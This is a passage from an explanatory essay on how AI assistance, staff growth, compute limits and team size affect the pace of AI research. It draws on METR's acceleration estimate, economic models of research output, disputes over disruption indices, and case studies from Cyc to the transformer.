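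A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose writing code took 40% of an engineer's time in 2024, and the other 60% went to deciding what to build, checking results and waiting for experiments. If coding became 45 times faster and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish the same work in about 61% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, according to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck.

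Much of the extra code may also be less useful. Engineers who can get code with little effort will ask for tools they use once, or try five versions of a program and keep one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found signs of this among software developers, according to an account by MIT Sloan. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase correspondingly. At the upper end, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. These developers weren't building frontier models, but gains at an AI lab should also shrink as the measure gets closer to something users want.

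#### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask employees how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic did so for a risk report in February 2026, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the results unconvincing because of the sample size, the way the questions were framed, and earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each of 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still be poor judges of their own speed.

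Even with an accurate figure for staff productivity, experts disagree about how much it would speed up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. The post guesses that people working 5 times faster would be enough, and interprets another forecasting model as implying about 8 times.

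#### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

A better approach is to measure results directly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to thezvi, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. One of METR's measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Including scores for unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

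This is compatible with the Opus 5.5 system card, because the card was about acceleration *due to AI*, while METR's factor of two includes every cause. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for a little over half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress somewhat more than 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic also had far more employees and compute than a year earlier, but that can't easily explain the whole change, because both had been growing very fast in the earlier period too.

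METR's evidence is the best available on this question, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### Revenue per employee

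Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year because sales grew much faster than headcount. This doesn't mean that each researcher achieved nearly five times as much. According to the prospectus, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Better models probably account for some of that increase, but a company can also sell more of a model it has already finished.

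Revenue per employee can miss research progress, most clearly at a lab that does only research. A lab that sells nothing has zero revenue per employee, even if it makes the most important discovery of the year. The figure will rise sharply once the lab starts selling, though the discovery may be years old by then.

Outsourcing also affects revenue per employee. Epoch AI notes that this figure depends heavily on the industry and, based on an annual report, puts it at $5.1 million for Nvidia, which has other companies manufacture its chips. Anthropic likewise rents most of its compute. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.01 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and a year later it spent 55 cents. Its revenue had overtaken this spending, which is important to investors but could have happened without any change in the speed of its research.

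## How adding researchers changes the rate of progress

Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, but its faster progress doesn't show what the new employees contributed, because the company also gained chips and made more use of AI. To isolate the effect of staff, economists and AI researchers use models of how research output depends on the number of researchers. In most of these models, ten times as many researchers produce less than ten times as much, because people have to coordinate, repeat each other's work, share a limited supply of chips and differ in skill, and sometimes none of them has the idea they need.

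### Coordination

In the 1960s, Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which finished late even though IBM kept adding programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Programmers call this Brooks's law, though Brooks admitted it was an oversimplification.

Part of the reason is training. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager hires ten more. The new hires contribute nothing for the first two months and take up half of the experienced programmers' time. After two months, half of the work is still left, and all twenty people need another two weeks to finish it, so the hiring has delayed the project by two weeks. If the original ten had a year of work left, however, the same hiring would cut the time to finish from twelve months to seven and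 a half.

AI research has no fixed end, so it is more like the longer project, and training new people is usually worth the time. But a lab that keeps growing also has to keep spending time on training. At least 63% of the people working at Anthropic in September 2026 had been there for less than a year.

Brooks also pointed out that communication grows faster than the team. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If every pair had to talk for five minutes a week, each member of the 10-person team would spend 45 minutes talking, and each member of the 100-person team would spend more than eight hours.

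Dividing 100 people into ten teams of ten reduces the number of pairs who need to communicate from 4,950 to 495, made up of 450 pairs within the teams and 45 pairs of team leaders. The disadvantage is that news between teams now passes through two leaders. If someone on the data team changes how the training text is formatted, the person whose code depends on the old format may find out only when a run fails.

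Brooks's formula counts every conversation that could happen, but most of them don't need to. A researcher can write up an experiment once for 99 colleagues to read. Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late project makes it later, is also too strong. In 1991, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick reported from computer simulations of software projects that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later.

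### Duplication

Even researchers who never need to talk to each other can waste effort by trying the same thing. If two teams test the same training method in the same week, the second test adds little. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. Returns also diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an analysis of how fast AI could improve its own software, treats this as a separate effect.

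The *idea production function* includes both effects. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a version with compute in it. Without compute, it is:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × L^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms so far, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. The *parallelisation exponent*, λ, describes how well researchers can work side by side. At λ = 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they gain less:

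| Staff multiplied by | Effort at λ = 0.4 | Effort at λ = 0.7 | Effort at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 6.3 times | 25 times | 100 times |

Large differences in staff therefore become much smaller differences in research effort. OpenAI has somewhere between 14 and 150 times as many research staff as Safe Superintelligence. That would give it 3 to 7 times the research effort at λ = 0.4, and 6 to 33 times at λ = 0.7. Differences in growth shrink as well. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that Google DeepMind's staff was growing 1.4-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold at Anthropic. If research staff grew as fast as total staff, research effort at λ = 0.4 would grow 14% a year at Google DeepMind and 42% at Anthropic.

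Nobody outside the labs has measured λ for AI research, so 0.4 and 0.7 are only illustrations. λ also need not be the same at every team size. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers make as much progress as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which is believable. But the same exponent implies that they make only as much progress as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems far too low.

For very large teams, a constant λ is too optimistic. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that any constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test each improvement before planning the next. AI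 research has similar delays because many steps in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier steps. Extra chips therefore let a lab run more experiments at once without making any single experiment much shorter.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools and methods for dividing up their work and combining the results. A lab with good simulators, shared experiment logs and well-designed software can use more people at once than a lab without them. On this view, λ would stay fairly high until the team reaches a certain size and then fall towards zero, and better tools would raise that size.

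Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time, and seeing at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. The fixed time limit separates the effect of duplicated work from the effect of improvements getting harder to find as research goes on.

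### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in industries, products and firms by dividing the growth rate of some result by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They found the same pattern in farming. According to MIT Sloan, the number of researchers working on crop yields rose between 3-fold and 25-fold, depending on the crop, but yields grew no faster.

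Progress would probably have slowed badly if chip companies had kept the number of researchers they had in 1971, so these results don't show that hiring is useless. They also don't give a value for λ, because duplication and harder problems both reduce productivity. At λ = 1, the 18-fold increase in researchers would mean that each doubling had become 18 times harder. At λ = 0.4, those researchers would supply only about 3.2 times the effort, so each doubling would have become about 3.2 times harder and duplication would account for the rest of the increase.

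Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Each doubling adds as many transistors per chip as all previous doublings combined, so today's chip researchers are far more productive than those of 1971 when measured by transistors added. The right measure for AI is just as unclear, because nobody knows whether a tenfold cut in training costs is worth as much today as it was ten years ago.

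AI software may also be an exception to the general pattern. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers in the field has grown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find the two rates roughly equal. They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, have both been tripling each year.

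If inputs are already growing that fast, a one-off increase has a limited effect. A lab that doubles its researchers and its research compute overnight, then keeps growing at the old rate, has the inputs it would otherwise have had about seven and a half months later, because inputs that triple each year double in that time. Its progress speeds up at first, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner. In the long run, its algorithms are at most seven and a half months ahead of where they would have been. This limit holds for any λ, as long as improvements keep getting harder to find. Doubling only the researchers would gain less time.

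### Limits on compute

How much less depends on how well people can make up for missing chips. Economists describe this with a *constant-elasticity function*. With equal weights on compute (K) and labour (L), it is:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and extra people are useless without it. Above 1, people can replace chips fairly well, for example by designing experiments so carefully that they need fewer of them. At exactly 1 the formula above doesn't work, because ρ is zero, and output is the square root of K × L instead. The table shows what happens when a lab hires but buys no chips:

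| Labour multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |

At σ = 0.5, output can never reach twice its original level, however many people the lab hires. Increasing staff tenfold brings output most of the way to that limit, and a further tenfold increase adds almost nothing. At σ = 2, output has no such limit.

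Duplication reduces these gains further. In Whitfill and Wu's model, λ applies to the combined output of labour and compute. Ten times the staff with no new chips would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 (σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4) to 2.8 (σ = 2 and λ = 0.7). But if the estimate of λ comes from labs that were short of chips, using it together with σ would count the same shortage twice.

#### Two estimates that contradict each other

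Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages at these labs rose while compute became much cheaper. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Otherwise, the ratio should stay roughly the same. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

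The labs bought far more compute per employee, and the estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes people and chips good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The second estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

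Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide:

- They had only one figure for how labs divide compute between research and training, a report about OpenAI in 2024. They applied its ratio of one to three to every company and every year. This means that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changes in their data, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.
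- Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a market research firm, and include salespeople and office staff. This does no harm if the share of researchers stayed constant, but OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2016 and had a sales force by 2024.
- They had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and guess which chips each company was using.

The uncertainty is larger than it looks, because the two estimates lead to opposite hiring decisions. A lab short of chips would hire more researchers if it believed the first estimate, but would stop hiring until it had more chips if it believed the second.

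#### Slow corporations

With such poor data, some researchers turn to thought experiments. In one from 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies that all use the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading lab | Normal mix of a leading lab | World's best |
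| Time available | One week | One year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Greenblatt argues that if cutting labour slows progress that much, adding labour should speed it up by about as much. AutomatedCorp, a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and think 50 times as fast, should therefore make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

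Headcount accounts for the smaller part of that gain. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, but Greenblatt uses λ = 0.3 at that scale to account for duplicated work, so the extra researchers contribute a factor of only 3.2. If the gains multiply, speed and ability must account for the remaining factor of six. For the smaller step from 800 people to 4,000, Greenblatt uses λ = 0.7. So even Greenblatt, who expects automated research to be very fast, thinks that hiring brings sharply diminishing returns beyond a few thousand people.

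The argument assumes that cutting an input and increasing it have symmetric effects, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little wheat, but a hundred times the usual water doesn't help much. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either people or chips useless, so today's balance between them probably isn't special.

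Several readers challenged this in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One pointed out that labs had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and it would do badly partly because today's methods were developed for a very different ratio. If it had always worked with that ratio, it would have automated far more of its experiments. Similarly, a real lab that suddenly doubles its staff may get little from the new researchers in the first year and much more once it has reorganised.

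Another reader argued that the number of near-frontier experiments matters more than total compute, and that this number had not grown. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models or taught models to use tools by experimenting on a model as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Others answered that some ideas developed on small models, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, still work on very large ones, and that a lab short of compute could aim for a smaller final model. Both sides have a point, which suggests that σ differs between kinds of research. Work on basic training methods can use small models more often than work on abilities that only large models have.

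#### What a small increase in staff is worth

Cunningham and colleagues also call the evidence on σ inconclusive, but for small changes they use a rule that doesn't require knowing it. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, a small percentage increase in an input raises research effort by about that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At that share, 10% more researchers would raise research effort by about 3%. The rule doesn't work for a tenfold increase, because the share itself would change.

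They would like labs to publish better data. The most reliable method would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but that is expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. I would trust the answers about as much as engineers' estimates of their own speed, but they would be better than nothing.

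Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI could replace growth in staff altogether, with better models speeding up research enough to keep progress accelerating without additional people or training compute. They measure models' ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. If research inputs and efficiency grow equally fast, each point gained has to raise research effort by about 15% for the process to sustain itself.

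Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. If it passed 15% and stayed there, a lab with a constant staff could keep accelerating, and comparing staff growth between labs would no longer be useful.

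A shortage of chips could still prevent this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI taking over research tasks from people, leaves that possibility to future research.

### Unequal skill

All these formulas ignore differences between researchers. If a lab's first 100 researchers each contribute 10 units of progress a year, and it then hires 900 who contribute 1 unit each, its staff grows tenfold but its yearly output less than doubles, from 1,000 units to 1,900.

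Scientific publishing is very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

Price's law, a more extreme claim popular in business writing, holds that half of all the work comes from the square root of the number of people, so in a company of 10,000, 100 people would do half of it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed it for scientific papers in the 1960s, but later tests on publication data mostly failed to support it. It also fits Lotka's pattern poorly. If nobody writes more than ten papers, the authors in the example above number about 155 and write 293 papers. The square root of 155 is about 12, and the 12 or 13 most productive authors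 write about 85 of the papers, or 29%.

Paper counts are also a doubtful measure of skill. Senior researchers get their names on papers that others mostly wrote, and early success brings money and good students, which lead to more papers. Someone who spends a year fixing a lab's training software may publish nothing and still be essential to making its model work.

Some heads of AI companies prefer small teams of excellent researchers to larger teams of mixed skill. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Dario Amodei said that talent density beats talent mass, and that he would prefer a team of 100 excellent, committed people to a team of 1,000 that included 200 such people. The larger team has twice as many excellent people, so Amodei must be claiming that the other 800 do harm, for example by making it harder for colleagues to trust each other's work. Mark Zuckerberg told investors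 in July 2025 that small, talent-dense teams seemed to be the best arrangement for frontier research.

Both companies had an interest in making this claim. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI and was competing with it for recruits, who may be attracted by the idea of joining an elite team. Meta was reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million, which is easier to justify to shareholders if a few people account for most of the progress. Neither company kept its total staff small. Anthropic has grown more than fivefold since Amodei's remark, and Meta's AI division had nearly 3,000 people three months after Zuckerberg's. They may have meant only the core research teams, in which case the claim doesn't apply to how many people the whole company needs.

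The case for small teams also assumes that a lab can recognise the best people before hiring them. If it can't, it may have to hire many people to get them. If one researcher in 200 is exceptional and nobody can tell which, a lab of 50 has a 22% chance of employing at least one exceptional researcher, and a lab of 1,000 has a 99% chance. The larger lab would look inefficient per person but would be much more likely to make the breakthrough.

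### Missing ideas

Sometimes progress requires a new method rather than more work on the known ones. Suppose that 100 groups each have a 1% chance of finding it. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if the groups are pursuing only 10 distinct approaches, and all groups with the same approach succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%.

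Researchers who read the same papers and studied under the same professors are likely to have similar ideas. Trammell thinks this overlap is worse among AI agents, because copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This assumes that a second attempt at the same approach is worthless, which is often wrong. A group may have the right idea and fail because of a bug. Suppose each of the 10 approaches has a 10% chance of being right, and each group that tries a right approach has a 10% chance of getting it to work. One group then has the same 1% chance as before, but with ten groups on each approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%, not 10%. Adding people helps most when the idea already exists and the hard part is getting it to work.

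#### Could a small group find the decisive idea?

If AGI depends on one missing idea, a small group might find it before the big labs do. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small project could build an AI that improved itself so fast that it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small contributions from many organisations, none of which would get far ahead. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, defended a version of Yudkowsky's position in the essay series *Foom & Doom*.

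The argument depends on four premises, the first of which is that *a compact idea is missing*. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although their brains are built much alike and evolution had little time to add many separate inventions. Byrnes adds that much of the human cortex seems to run a similar learning algorithm whatever it is learning, and doubts that further scaling will take large language models to AGI. Hanson answers that humans pulled ahead because they could learn from each other and build up knowledge over generations, so their abilities come from an enormous number of small discoveries. The progress of language models supports Hanson, since it has needed far more data, chips and engineering than anyone would expect if one insight were enough. Byrnes can reply that this only shows how language models develop.

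The argument also requires that *a few people can find the idea*. This is the easiest premise to accept, because new concepts usually start with one person or a few people, but it is weak evidence for any particular group. If 1,000 small groups each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, but any particular one will almost certainly fail. An investor's belief in small groups in general is therefore no reason to believe in the one asking for money.

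Next, the group must be able to *test its idea without a huge amount of compute*. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in principle general intelligence doesn't require a data centre, and Byrnes expects the missing method to need far less compute than today's models. However, the brain is only evidence of what a finished design needs. Finding the design could take many failed experiments, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, a group with few chips might discard the right idea or be unable to prove that it works.

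Finally, *there must be little left to do once the idea works*, or larger competitors will catch up. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability might take between 0 and 30 person-years, which thirty people could do in a year. Hanson would expect the idea to leak or other groups to find it, and organisations with more people and chips to then improve on it faster than its inventors. AI researchers change jobs often and competitors study each other's products closely, so a lead of more than a year or two seems unlikely to me unless the remaining work is that small.

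A simple idea that explained most of human intelligence would probably also be easier to find, test and finish, so accepting the first premise is a reason to be more confident in the others. This is why the two sides still disagree so strongly. People who reject the first premise expect the largest labs to win, while those who accept it think the number of people at those labs hardly matters until somebody has the idea.

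### Which work divides well

How much extra staff help also depends on the task. The ratings below are judgements based on the mechanisms described above, not measurements.

| Work | How well it divides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking training data | Very well | Each item stands alone, and a mistake in one doesn't spoil the others |
| Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Well | Teams can work separately once they agree on a format |
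| Looking for flaws in a finished model | Well at first | Testers increasingly find the same flaws |
| Making code run faster on chips | Fairly well | Engineers can check quickly whether a change helps, but each program has a maximum speed |
| Comparing training methods | As far as compute allows | Every comparison needs chips |
| Running the final training run | Poorly | Later steps wait for earlier ones, and one bug can stop everybody |
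| Choosing a model's overall design | Poorly | The parts have to fit together, so someone must understand all of them |
| Finding a new research direction | Poorly among people who think alike | Additional people repeat the same approaches |

Hiring 500 people could affect progress very differently at two labs that each have 1,000 research staff. A lab that mainly needs more training data can put the new hires to work within weeks, but new hires can't shorten a long training run that another lab is waiting for.

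Hiring for the tasks that divide well also makes the remaining tasks a greater limit on progress. This effect, known as Amdahl's law, applies to algorithms as well as to an engineer's working day. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm whose total compute is the sum of what two necessary processes use. If each process uses half of the compute and researchers can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however many people work on it.

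## What past and present projects show

Finding out whether larger teams have discovered more requires records of past work, because formulas can only show how a larger team might gain or lose. The largest body of evidence covers scientific papers, patents and software, and researchers still dispute what it means. Records of AI projects are more relevant, but there are far fewer of them.

### Small and large teams in science

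In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared the work of small and large teams between 1954 and 2014. Their data included more than 44 million journal articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, according to the study's website, *Small Teams Disrupt*.

They scored each work on a *disruption index*. The idea is that a disruptive paper replaces the work it builds on, so later authors cite it alone. When a paper only develops existing ideas, later authors cite it together with its predecessors. The formula is:

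D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2.

In all three datasets, disruption fell as teams grew. In an early version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) reported that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for topic, so most of it doesn't come from different people preferring different team sizes.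 The software evidence was thinner than the headline number suggests, because the scores in that version were based on a network of only 26,900 projects.

Small teams tended to build on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans compares the work of big teams to sequels to blockbuster films. Some experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, still need a massive collaboration, according to the same article.

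The pattern held in 90% of disciplines but not in computing and engineering, which is the most relevant result for AI. Wu and colleagues point out that their data covered only journals, whereas these fields publish mainly at conferences. Both famous AI papers discussed below appeared at conferences, as did much of the other work that led to today's models.

### The dispute over the disruption index

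*SciSciNet*, a database for research on science, reproduces the original pattern for 48.6 million papers. The database is open, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The dispute is about what the index measures.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) argues that the index depends too much on the length of a paper's reference list. If the paper with a score of 0.2 had cited one more source, a famous one that 1,800 other papers also cite, R would rise from 120 to 1,920 and the score would fall to 0.02. If 30 of the 60 papers that cited only this paper had also cited the famous source, the score would be −0.01, even though the paper's contribution would be the same in both cases.

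Larger teams cite more references, so the index tends to give them lower scores whatever they discover. In 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had a tiny effect, which became positive once they included suitable controls. They also object to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, because most papers score close to zero and a very small change in score can move a paper past many others.

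Lin, Li and Wu replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025). They reproduced the positive effect when they counted citations from only the first five years after publication, as Petersen and colleagues had done. With ten years or more, the effect was negative again, even after they controlled for references and citations. They think small teams' work takes longer to get noticed, so a short period makes it look less disruptive than it is.

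Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until every team size had reference lists of similar length, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations over 2 years or 30, so a short citation period can't explain the rise. They also designed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, the mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

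The new index ranks a Nobel Prize-winning paper above an ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. But part of this success may come from citation counts. If a paper has 1,000 citations, and 50 of the citing papers also cite a certain reference that has 100 citations in all, the paper scores 0.86 against that reference. A paper with 20 citations, one of them shared with the same reference, scores only 0.15, although the overlap is 5% in both cases. Large teams collect more citations, which could raise their scores. The random deletions could also overcorrect by removing the one predecessor a large team's paper really depends on. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

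Whether small or large teams appear more original depends on how one corrects for citation habits, so this literature can't support a general rule that small teams do more original work. It can't support the opposite rule for AI labs either, because the largest size group in the 2026 study is "ten or more authors", which would put DeepSeek's 200 contributors in the same group as Google's 3,000.

### Two large efforts that missed their aims

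Individual projects show what a team relied on and why it succeeded or failed, which citation counts can't do. Four well-known cases look like this:

| Project | People | Length | Money or hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | About 50 on average | 40 years | $200 million | A huge store of facts that never began to learn by itself |
| Fifth Generation | About 100 | 10 years | $417 million | Working parallel computers that found no market |
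| AlexNet | 3 | Roughly a year | Two graphics cards | By far the best image recognition of 2012 |
| Transformer | 8 | Roughly a year | Eight AI chips for the main result | Better translation, and later the basis of most language models |

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language by hand. Lenat expected the system to learn the rest by reading once it knew enough. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total effort at 2,000 person-years, for about 30 million assertions. An early plan had allowed 150 person-years for the first two phases. Over four decades, 2,000 person-years averages only 50 people at a time, so headcount would hardly have shown the scale of the effort.

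Writing down facts is easy to divide among people, so Cyc's problem was probably not coordination. Either the approach was wrong or the effort was still too small, and Lenat's estimates can support both views. Around 1990 he thought a million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense and Cyc needed 10% to 50%, which means at least 100 million assertions. By that standard, Cyc was badly understaffed. But he also said around then that some 10 million facts would let Cyc learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Cyc eventually had three times as many and still didn't reach that point.

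In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus disagrees that Cyc failed and places it "somewhere in between" success and failure. The company behind Cyc has survived for decades, which few AI companies do. That counts in favor of the business, but Lenat's aim was to build a machine that could learn for itself.

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to build a new kind of computer for AI, with many processors working in parallel and software written as logical rules. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion and a staff of around 100 young engineers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, they produced five models of the machine, one with 512 processors.

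The machines worked, but ordinary workstations improved quickly and soon outperformed them, and most AI researchers never adopted logic programming. Technical reviewers still found merit in the project. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the gains from parallel processing. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, named after the institute that ran the project, valued the training of a generation of computer scientists, though Tick had worked alongside the people under review. Watkins, drawing on a New York Times report, writes that the project trained hundreds of engineers and perhaps thousands. That is far more than Ishikawa's figure of 100, perhaps because engineers came and went and the companies that built the hardware had their own staff.

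Neither project was large by the standards of the computer industry. Japan's spending on the Fifth Generation over the whole decade was less than a third of the $1.5 billion IBM spent on research and development in 1982. Both projects also relied on hand-written logic, whereas most later progress in AI came from systems that learn from data. A team half the size with the same plan would presumably have failed too. Cyc and the Fifth Generation are therefore good evidence that staff can't rescue a wrong approach, but only weak evidence that large teams do worse than small ones.

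### Two small teams with large results

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

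The three of them could do this because other people had already done most of the work. Yann LeCun and others had developed this type of network in the 1980s. Nvidia had spent years making its graphics chips usable for general computing. The training images came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group had built by paying about 49,000 people through an online marketplace to label pictures. Counting the labellers would make the team one of the largest in the history of AI instead of one of the smallest.

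*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, has eight authors, nearly all at Google. They proposed a network that processes all the words of a text in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant the words are to each other. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips and beat the best earlier results in translating English into German. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to an older type of network in 2014. The organisers of a yearly translation contest had prepared the 4.5 million sentence pairs used for training. Google supplied the chips, much of the software and many colleagues who worked on the same problems.

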